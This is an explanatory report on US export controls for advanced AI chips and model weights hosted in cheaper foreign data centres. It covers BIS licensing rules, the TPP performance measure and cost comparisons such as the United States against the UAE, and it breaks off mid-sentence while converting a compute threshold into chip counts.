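# Hosting AI chips and model weights in lower-cost countries under export controls

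## Chips, model weights and what counts as an export

Large AI models run in data centres, which are full of specialised processors and can draw as much electricity as a town. AI companies can often get the power, land, capital or permits for them sooner or more cheaply outside the United States. But the United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, and at times it has also restricted exports of trained models. These restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR.

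Suppose a US developer has more customers for its model than it can serve. A company abroad offers it 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity, for less money and a year earlier than anything comparable at home. The law applies different rules to shipping chips there, sending a copy of the model and connecting to the site over a network.

### What crosses the border

The simplest arrangement is to ship chips. For export purposes, an advanced AI chip is a processor, or a server containing one, powerful enough to fall under the US export classifications 3A090.a or 4A090.a. These are physical goods with serial numbers and customs papers. A 50-megawatt site might hold about 30,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor that went on sale in 2024. Many such chips never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make them, and assemblers in Taiwan, Mexico or elsewhere build them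 into servers that go straight to the buyer.

The chips arrive empty. To run its model at the site, the developer must also copy over the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The program that applies them to a user's question is fairly short, and versions of it are often public. What the developer paid for in training is in the weights, and whoever copies them can run the model without its maker. The developer of a closed model therefore keeps them secret, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. For all their value they take up little room. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, makes a file of about one terabyte:

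10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

Storing each weight in two bytes, also a common format, doubles the file size. A portable drive can hold either version, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer the smaller one in about 13 minutes.

Serving customers also requires more copies of the weights. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight in a standard server hold about 1.1 terabytes, barely enough for one copy of this model. If all 30,000 chips served it, the site would hold well over a thousand complete copies, in machines that local staff can physically access.

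Customers can use a site over a network without receiving chips or weights. A chatbot user gets text back, while a company that rents the chips can train its own model on hardware it never possesses. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreign users run software remotely on a US server was not an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the exclusion for computing capacity.

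A developer may instead want only a spare copy abroad, encrypted, with the key kept at home. Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, storing encrypted technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold. The data must be unclassified. It must be encrypted end to end, so that no third party, including the storage company, gets the means to decrypt it. The cryptography must meet a US federal standard or work at least as well. And nobody may intentionally store the data in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. If passing on the content would need permission, knowingly passing on a key or password that decrypts it needs comparable permission. BIS wrote these provisions for "technology" and "software", and whether model weights are either is a separate legal question. A backup also can't serve customers until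 someone decrypts it and loads it onto chips, and the developer is then running its weights abroad.

### Owner, operator, customer and host

A data centre usually involves several companies. In the example, a pension fund might own the building, and a local firm might operate it, running the machines and controlling who enters. A US cloud company might own the chips and lease them to the developer, which is the operator's customer and has its own customers in dozens of countries. The host country is the one where the building is located.

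Export law can apply to any of these parties. The location of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of an ownership chain, is often decisive, whatever address appears on the purchase order. The place of incorporation also matters. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, a company that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there is a "foreign person", while the foreign branch of a US company counts as a US person for several purposes. A developer that sets up a local subsidiary to employ its engineers has therefore normally created a foreign person, and giving that subsidiary controlled information is regulated.

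When roles are split between companies, each can easily assume that another has dealt with the licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), advises data centres that lease out their own equipment to specify in the lease who will give exporters the information and commitments they need for a licence application. The host country's law also applies. BIS states that complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the other. That provision does not help a company that receives contradictory orders from the US and host governments.

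### Why governments care

The US case for controlling chips is mainly military. BIS said the purpose of its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Guidance from May 2025, summarised by Morgan Lewis, named nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare among the uses that worried BIS.

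A rival's armed forces could get that computing power through diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that BIS did not authorise. They could also rent the chips where they are, perhaps through a company with no visible military ties. BIS (2026) said it issued its November rule because such remote use of data centres in third countries could get around the limits on physical shipment.

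The main worry with model weights is theft. A thief can copy a terabyte of weights and leave the original in place, so the theft is harder to notice than that of a server, and nobody can recall the copy. However, the thief still needs chips to run the model, and newer models may overtake it within months, so the harm depends a good deal on what the stolen model can do.

Losing control of the site could cause all of this at once. A host government that seizes the building, or an army that occupies it, gets the chips and may get whatever weights are in their memory. The developer can turn to American courts and police at home, but abroad it depends on those of the host government, which may be the one seizing the site.

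Despite these dangers, the United States also has an interest in selling. BIS wrote in its 2023 rule that it had tried not to undercut US technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade, and its 2026 statement commits the United States to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology. A flat ban on foreign hosting would be simple to state, but it would give up both the sales and the cheaper capacity. In January 2025 BIS instead issued a rule, which it has since rescinded, that set conditions for access. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions would get the most advanced US models and the large chip clusters that train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

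### How the EAR work

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) gives BIS jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, with exceptions such as most published software. Being "subject to the EAR" does not by itself mean an item needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer within a country. Most of these items can be exported to most places without one. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

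The exporter first classifies the item on the Commerce Control List, which has ten subject categories, each with five groups. In the code 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; an E would mean technology. The counterpart code for computers is 4A090, so a chip and the server around it have different codes. The exporter then checks the classification against the destination to see whether a licence is required. The same server may need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead without one, for example under a licence exception, which is a standing authorisation with conditions.

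An exporter must then look at who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Shipments to parties on BIS's Entity List need a licence even when the item and the country would not otherwise require one. So do shipments for some end uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction. According to Morgan Lewis, ignorance is no defence to a breach of the item-based rules or the Entity List, but many of the end-use and end-user restrictions apply only where a party has "knowledge".

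BIS defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. An operator that declines to ask who its customers are may therefore be found to have "knowledge" of facts it deliberately avoided learning.

The controls cover exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so uploading a controlled file to a foreign server can count as an export. A re-export takes an item from one foreign country to another. Goods in transit are treated as going to their final destination, even if they pass through a friendly port. A transfer within a country is a change of end user or end use. An operator that sells its servers to another local firm, or lets the army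 use a commercial cluster, has made a transfer even if the machines don't move.

When someone in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the material on a screen or revealing it in conversation is enough. Abroad, the same act is a "deemed re-export" when the recipient comes from a third country, as when a Norwegian operator shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer. BIS exempts some releases to regular employees. The conditions are lightest for nationals of Country Group A:5, the close partners that receive the most favourable export treatment. For other nationalities, they can include screening for contacts with arms-embargoed countries. Export compliance therefore affects recruitment at sites that hire internationally.

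An export violation also affects later owners and users of the hardware. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. An operator that learns its second-hand servers were smuggled therefore cannot lawfully just keep running them. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule also covers parties who do not think of themselves as exporters, such as banks.

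The way these general terms apply has changed quickly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the chip rules in force since 19 November 2026 depend on the destination, where the companies involved are headquartered, and how much computing power a data centre provides to customers from arms-embargoed countries. BIS created a control on the weights of certain closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and formally rescinded that framework in the same November rule.

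### Why the rules follow foreign-made chips

A Taiwanese factory supplying a data centre in Malaysia may need permission from Washington. BIS claims jurisdiction over such sales in two ways. Under the first, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries.

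The foreign direct product rules, of which Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen, go further and can cover a product with no American parts. A product meets the first test if it results directly from specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, results directly from such technology or software. Chip designers rely heavily on American design software, and the leading factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so it is hard to make an advanced AI chip that does not meet this test. Each rule also has a second test, usually based on the destination or the end user, and BIS has jurisdiction only when the product meets both.

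The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that the parties instead promise each other accurate information without endorsing any country's law, but concedes that this leaves the contract less certain.

### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in a technical note to classification 3A090:

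TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and neural networks consist mostly of this step. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, one can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits.

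The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so the TPP is the same. When TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The figure is consistent with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which gives the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

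TPP measures peak arithmetic performance but not memory. Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s, compared with eight H200s. According to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a site's total TPP is the sum of the TPP of every integrated circuit. The developer's 30,000 H200s would have a total TPP of about 475 million.

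## How much a cheaper country saves

Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and their prices are much the same worldwide. A country with cheap land, labour and electricity can reduce only the remaining costs. A year's delay in getting power can cost an operator about as much as it would save in twelve years by locating in such a country.

### What a site costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion, or about 68 per cent. The other $14 billion covers the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land. The IT share may be higher. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) cite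 a Bank of America estimate of about 80 per cent.

Building costs differ between countries. Loynds (2026), in *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?*, reports estimates of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt for sites designed for AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes $10 million in the United States and about $6 million in China. Middle East AI News' *UAE could invest billions of dollars in overseas data centres* cites estimates from the consultancy Turner & Townsend of $8.35 million in the UAE and $10 million in Saudi Arabia. These estimates probably don't all cover the same equipment, but saving a fifth of the building cost looks attainable in a cheap location.

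Labour explains part of the difference. Quartz (2026) reports that US data-centre construction jobs pay up to 30 per cent more than ordinary ones. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale in the AI value chain* lists relatively cheap building labour among the Gulf's advantages. But much of the non-IT spending is on machinery, which a developer abroad still has to buy from the same few manufacturers. Bernstein analysts, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attribute about 6 per cent of total capital cost to generators and turbines, 5 per cent to transformers, 4 per cent to backup power supplies and 4 per cent to cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that land accounts for only about 1 per cent.

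The cost of bringing electricity to the site is harder to pin down. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025) cites a McKinsey assumption of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for power generation and transmission, or $220 million to $320 million for 100 megawatts. In some places the developer pays this directly, and in others a utility pays and recovers the money through its tariffs. Suppliers quoted in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom in EU, US* (Huang, 2026) complain that most cost models count the electricity a site consumes but not the power stations and the grid. A low price per kilowatt-hour may therefore come with a large connection bill for the developer, or with a subsidy from the host country's other electricity customers.

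### A 100-megawatt example

To compare one-off costs with running costs, one can turn the capital into a yearly charge:

Yearly cost = (IT capital × a₁) + (building capital × a₂) + (average power × 8,760 hours × price per kWh) + operations

The annuity factors a₁ and a₂ give the share of the capital that the owner must recover each year to repay it with interest. For an interest rate r and a life of n years:

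a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Servers fall behind newer ones long before the building wears out, so their factor is higher than the building's. In its model of a typical 1-gigawatt US site, Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the IT equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity. The modelled site draws 1.14 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the IT equipment, and cooling uses most of the difference.

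A 100-megawatt site would then use 100,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours, or about 709 million kilowatt-hours a year. With capital costs of $44 million per megawatt, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Capital cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $3.0 billion | $720 million | 73% |
| Building, electrical equipment, cooling, land | $1.4 billion | $182 million | 18% |
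| Electricity | – | $59 million | 6% |
| Staff, maintenance, water, local taxes (assumed) | – | $30 million | 3% |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $991 million | 100% |

The total excludes tax on profits. It is probably a little high, since Epoch AI's model gives $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $850 million for 100 megawatts. How long the hardware lasts affects the yearly cost far more than any difference in electricity prices. Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. For 100 megawatts, the difference is about $600 million a year, ten times the electricity bill.

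Suppose hardware costs the same in the host country as in the US, but the building costs 20 per cent less and electricity is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. Suppose also that half of the $30 million for operations is wages, and that wages there are half the US level. The owner saves about $36 million a year on the building, $21 million on electricity and $7.5 million on staff. The total is about $65 million, or 6.6 per cent of the yearly cost.

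Higher interest rates could cancel nearly all of the saving. If the IT equipment lasts five years and the building fifteen, raising the rate from 6 to 8 per cent adds about $59 million a year to costs. BCG gives a yield of 6.58 per cent for the A+ rated venture behind Hyperion, Meta's very large US site. Lenders may well want more than that for a site in a foreign country whose government they trust less.

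### Electricity against an earlier start

At full load, a 100-megawatt site uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each cent cut from the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $8.8 million a year. That is 1.2 per cent of the example's $720 million annual cost for chips, servers and network, and free electricity would save only $59 million a year.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues set such savings against the cost of delay. They modelled a 100-megawatt site in ten countries, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, and projected its construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, with new chips every four. To this they added a terminal value of eight times average yearly operating earnings. They discounted future money at about 6 per cent a year after inflation. For each country they averaged two cases: in one the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the other it starts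 earlier with gas turbines or engines on the site. The result, which they call life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for a US site. The model gives these losses for changes at that site:

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
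| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Immediate tax write-off of equipment ends | $61 million |
| Extra cooling, compared with a cool climate | $60 million |

They estimate the all-in US electricity price at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each one-cent change in that price is worth roughly $59 million over the life of the site, and a six-month delay costs as much as a 6-cent increase. A host country that connects a site six months later than the United States would therefore have to charge only about 1.5 cents to make up for the delay.

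At full capacity the modelled site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a six-month delay postpones up to $1.2 billion of sales. The owner loses much less than that, because it makes the sales later and also pays for the chips later. Most of the loss comes simply from the discount rate. Pushing $10 billion back by a year at 6 per cent costs 10 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about $0.57 billion, which is close to the modelled $543 million. (The model discounts year by year, so a delay that moves the chip purchase into the next year looks cheaper than it should. That is why a year's delay costs less than two delays of six months.)

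Delay is therefore very costly only if the site is very profitable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a starting price of $10 per chip-hour, slightly below the cheapest on-demand offer they found in May 2026, but they acknowledge that large customers on long contracts usually pay less. At half that price, the site would take in about $1.2 billion in a full year, against yearly costs of nearly $1 billion in the example above, so a delay would sacrifice little profit. The researchers accept that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. A developer that expects AI computing to become a low-margin business should therefore give cheap electricity more weight than their table does.

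However, delay costs more than the table suggests if the chips have already arrived. In the example, chips and servers waiting in a warehouse for electricity cost $60 million a month. Developers usually avoid this by taking delivery at the end of construction, but that may get harder as they sign longer contracts with chip suppliers. Export licensing can also leave a finished building without chips, which costs about $15 million a month in the example. The Middle East Institute warned in January 2026 that such delays can seriously reduce the return on a site, because newer chips soon overtake those the buyer is waiting for.

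### The United States against the UAE

The UAE ranked first of the ten countries in the model, with a life-cycle value 3.5 per cent above that of the United States, which ranked second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a 100-megawatt site takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States. Germany, at 42 months, came last. The United States would lead if its projects took nine months less, but would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer.

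These estimates do not account for the war with Iran, and the two-month gap between the leaders is smaller than the uncertainty about either figure. The US estimate started from twenty projects in Epoch AI's database. Those with on-site power took an average of 13 months, and those with grid power took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, mainly because they expected queues to lengthen and suspected that fast projects were overrepresented in the database. Without that adjustment, the US average would be 19 months, shorter than the UAE's.

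The UAE figure is based largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, an Abu Dhabi campus that the state-backed company G42 is building with OpenAI as its main user. Epoch AI dated the first land clearing to June 2025 and projected, from satellite images taken that November, that two buildings would be running by December 2026. Neither country's figure includes site selection and initial permitting, which typically take six to 18 months in the United States, according to Quartz. A government that can grant permits in weeks may therefore have a larger lead than the model shows.

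An earlier comparison of the same two countries, GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, also took a 100-megawatt site and concluded that total costs were similar. The United States had cheaper energy, a milder climate and an experienced construction industry, while its main drawbacks were more expensive buildings and slow permits. GovAI called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a site of that size in the UAE, and it left out differences in the time to connect to the grid. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion, about 50 per cent above the initial forecast, according to The National's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026). The overrun of about $10 billion is more than two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for everything except IT at a typical 1-gigawatt site.

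The war, in which Iran has struck data centres in the Gulf, changes the ranking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran two further scenarios for the UAE:

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT construction cost | War insurance, per year | UAE value compared with US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | none | none | none | +3.5% |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | −1.7% |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% of capital cost | −7.8% |

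In the prolonged war the UAE falls to sixth place. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), co-written by two of the model's authors, describes the assumptions of the short-war run as relatively conservative and notes that satellite images show work on Stargate UAE continuing. The insurance assumption does look low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, ten times the rate in their short-war run.

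All these runs assume that a chip brings in the same revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries fell within a 10 per cent band, with South Korea's 23 per cent higher. Raising revenue by 5 per cent increases life-cycle value by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice the UAE's pre-war lead. A developer with customers waiting in a region could reasonably build there even if the site cost more.

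### Other reasons to build abroad

Most explanations of the Gulf's appeal, including Just Security's, still cite cheap energy. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* says low-cost electricity can also be a major advantage for Sweden. US developers seem to care more about getting electricity early. On-site gas power costs more per kilowatt-hour than the grid in most markets, but they are paying extra to start sooner. The energy research firm Cleanview found that the developers of about 30 per cent of planned US data centres expect to use on-site power. Britain also continues to attract data centres, as McKinsey points out, although its industrial electricity costs about three times as much as America's.

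According to McKinsey, electricity matters more with less capable chips because they use more energy for the same amount of computing. If export rules limited a host country to such chips, its power price would make up a larger share of the cost of each answer the model gives.

Limits on the US grid explain more of the interest in foreign sites. Connecting a new power source took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s, and a new data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years to connect. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. On-site gas helps, but GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company's main problem is a shortage of power and that it has no surplus of computing capacity. Asked what would most speed up the supply of computing,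 OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons", according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*.

Local opposition adds to the delay. In July 2026, New York became the first US state to enact a moratorium on new data centres, and over three years opponents have helped stop projects worth at least $85 billion, according to Quaglione's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (2026). The United States is still one of the fastest places to build, because developers can move to Texas or another welcoming state. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running in 13 months. The US limits are therefore a strong motive to build abroad mainly for developers that have run out of good domestic sites or fear they will. GovAI lists hedging against US delays as one possible reason for the interest in the UAE.

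Such a developer would have to wait if it did not build abroad. The developer in the opening example could have 50 megawatts abroad a year earlier than at home. This would add about $270 million in life-cycle value, half the modelled cost of a year's delay for 100 megawatts. Twelve years of the lower costs assumed above, discounted at the same 6 per cent, would save it roughly the same amount.

Government money is another attraction. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, according to NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips*. Sovereign investors can wait longer for returns than private funds, which must return capital on a fixed schedule, and they may want an AI industry as much as a profit. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that US cloud companies saw the UAE as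 a source of energy and capital they argued they could not get at home.

But investors can also fund data centres outside their own country. Weeks after closing its fund, MGX joined other investors in buying Aligned Data Centers, a US operator, in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE project* quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, as saying that the UAE also agreed to fund AI infrastructure in the United States at least as large as its own. The largest US technology companies need such money least because they pay for much of their construction from profits. For smaller developers, it may determine whether a site gets built, particularly if the investor insists on building in its own country.

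These agreements also secure scarce capacity and access to a market. The 2025 US–UAE deal provided for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, 20 per cent for G42 and the rest for US companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The US government's reasons for agreeing included new markets for chips and cloud services and Gulf investment in US-led AI, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* explains.

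Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's head start is worth. But US companies would still owe some US tax on their worldwide profits, and by moving abroad they would give up US state incentives worth $338 million in the model.

### What security takes back

A foreign site may also need war insurance, more guards and monitoring, staff to handle licence reports, and extra protection for the model weights. Few public figures exist for most of these costs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for about 100 megawatts in each country. The approvals were conditional on meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute urged the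 department to publish these requirements so that companies could plan their investments.

In the 100-megawatt example, choosing the cheaper host country saved $65 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the capital cost. To show how much security that saving could pay for, the table below compares it with several possible costs. The insurance rates and the cost of delay come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The table spreads the cost of delay over twelve years at 6 per cent interest. The staffing, lost output and interest rate are assumptions.

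| Extra cost of the foreign site | Cost per year | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 security and compliance staff at $150,000 each | $15 million | 23% |
| Safeguards reduce the chips' output by 2% | $20 million | 30% |
| War insurance at 0.5% of capital cost | $22 million | 34% |
| Six-month delay | $42 million | 65% |
| War insurance at 1% of capital cost | $44 million | 68% |
| Interest rate of 8% instead of 6% | $59 million | 90% |

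Insurance at the lower rate and a six-month delay together cost $64 million, which cancels almost all of the saving. A 10 per cent rise in the cost of the building would add another $18 million a year and turn the saving into a loss. These are the conditions of the short-war run, in which the UAE also fell behind the United States. Insuring the entire site at the wartime price of 5 per cent would cost $220 million a year, more than three times the saving.

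The cost of lost output applies in peaceful countries too. Because the chips cost so much, any safeguard that slows them down or takes them out of service is expensive, even if the safeguard itself is cheap. A 6.6 per cent loss of output alone would cancel the saving. With the 2 per cent loss and the extra staff, a host country that needed no war insurance and offered the same interest rate would still save the developer about $30 million a year, or 3 per cent of the yearly cost. A delay of a little over four months would use up that saving.

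## When US law requires a licence for AI chips abroad

Waiting a few months for a licence can cancel out everything a developer saves by building in a cheaper country. Since 19 November 2026, under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whether an exporter needs a licence has depended on the item, the destination country, where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whom the data centre will serve. This interim final rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

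Once an item counts as an advanced chip, the destination country, the buyer's parent company or the customers can each trigger the licence requirement. A buyer whose parent company triggers it needs a licence even if the chips are going to a friendly country. The Entity List and the older rules on weapons-related uses also apply.

### The item

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the control by splitting one large chip into several small ones. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the thresholds for a lower band, 3A090.b. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and newer data-centre chips are further above it.

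Some servers have a different main classification, for instance because they contain encryption hardware. BIS gives these servers a code ending in ".z", and it confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its controls on chip buyers with Chinese parent companies also cover them.

Where the chip was made also makes little difference, because the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, according to Morrison Foerster.

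A host country that designs its own chip instead of buying from Nvidia may still face US export controls. The factories that could make an advanced logic chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or the factories can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

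### The destination

Sending advanced chips to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence. BIS uses D:1 for countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 for missile-technology concerns, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:4 matters most for cheap hosting because it includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, although special terms apply to the UAE. These requirements existed before the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November rule restored them.

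BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Unlike in the D groups, chips sent to these five countries need no destination licence if they are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. So a US cloud company can fill its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but not one in Saudi Arabia.

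The exclusion requires monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, places this requirement in section 743.10 of the EAR and says the first monthly cycle begins on 1 December 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the reports. That may be a server assembler in Taiwan or Mexico, so a US buyer's exemption may depend on its supplier's reports.

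Whether a licence is needed also depends on who buys the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". In the opening example, a US cloud company owned the chips and could probably use the exclusion in Malaysia even with a local firm running the machines. If the local firm instead bought the chips and rented them to the US developer, it would probably need a licence, even if every chip served an American company. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a developer that only connects over a network does not receive the chips.

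The licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A US company that sells its H200 servers to a Malaysian buyer after four years would need a licence, because the chips will still be far above the threshold in 2030. That lowers the servers' resale value, or at least slows the sale.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower place in the export-control system. A developer who plans to use a building for fifteen years and replace its chips every four therefore can't assume that a country not on the list today will still be off it when the next chips are delivered.

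### The ultimate parent

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. A Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one even if Norwegians run it and all its customers are European. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

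It issued that guidance because exporters were no longer sure the requirement existed. The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule divided the world into three tiers. A small group of close allies could have bought chips with few restrictions, while China and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. More than 120 countries in between would have had national caps on computing power. The standard cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. US cloud companies would also have faced limits on how much of their capacity they could place outside the top tier.

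Chip and AI executives objected that the rule would hold back development, and EU officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule took effect immediately, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with its licensing requirements. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce those requirements and would replace the rule.

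The announcement caused confusion because it left the text of the regulations unchanged. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licensing system, so an exporter could think that BIS had suspended it along with everything else. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it had not suspended the requirement.

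For a year, some companies may have shipped chips without a licence to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, believing this was legal. According to an article on Mondaq, the guidance referred exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests that BIS expects them to review their past sales. The November rule removed the tiers and caps from the regulations, along with the separate control on model weights.

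### The data centre's customers

The new section 744.24 applies to data centres anywhere. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the EAR.

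To convert the threshold into chips, one divides it by the TPP of each:

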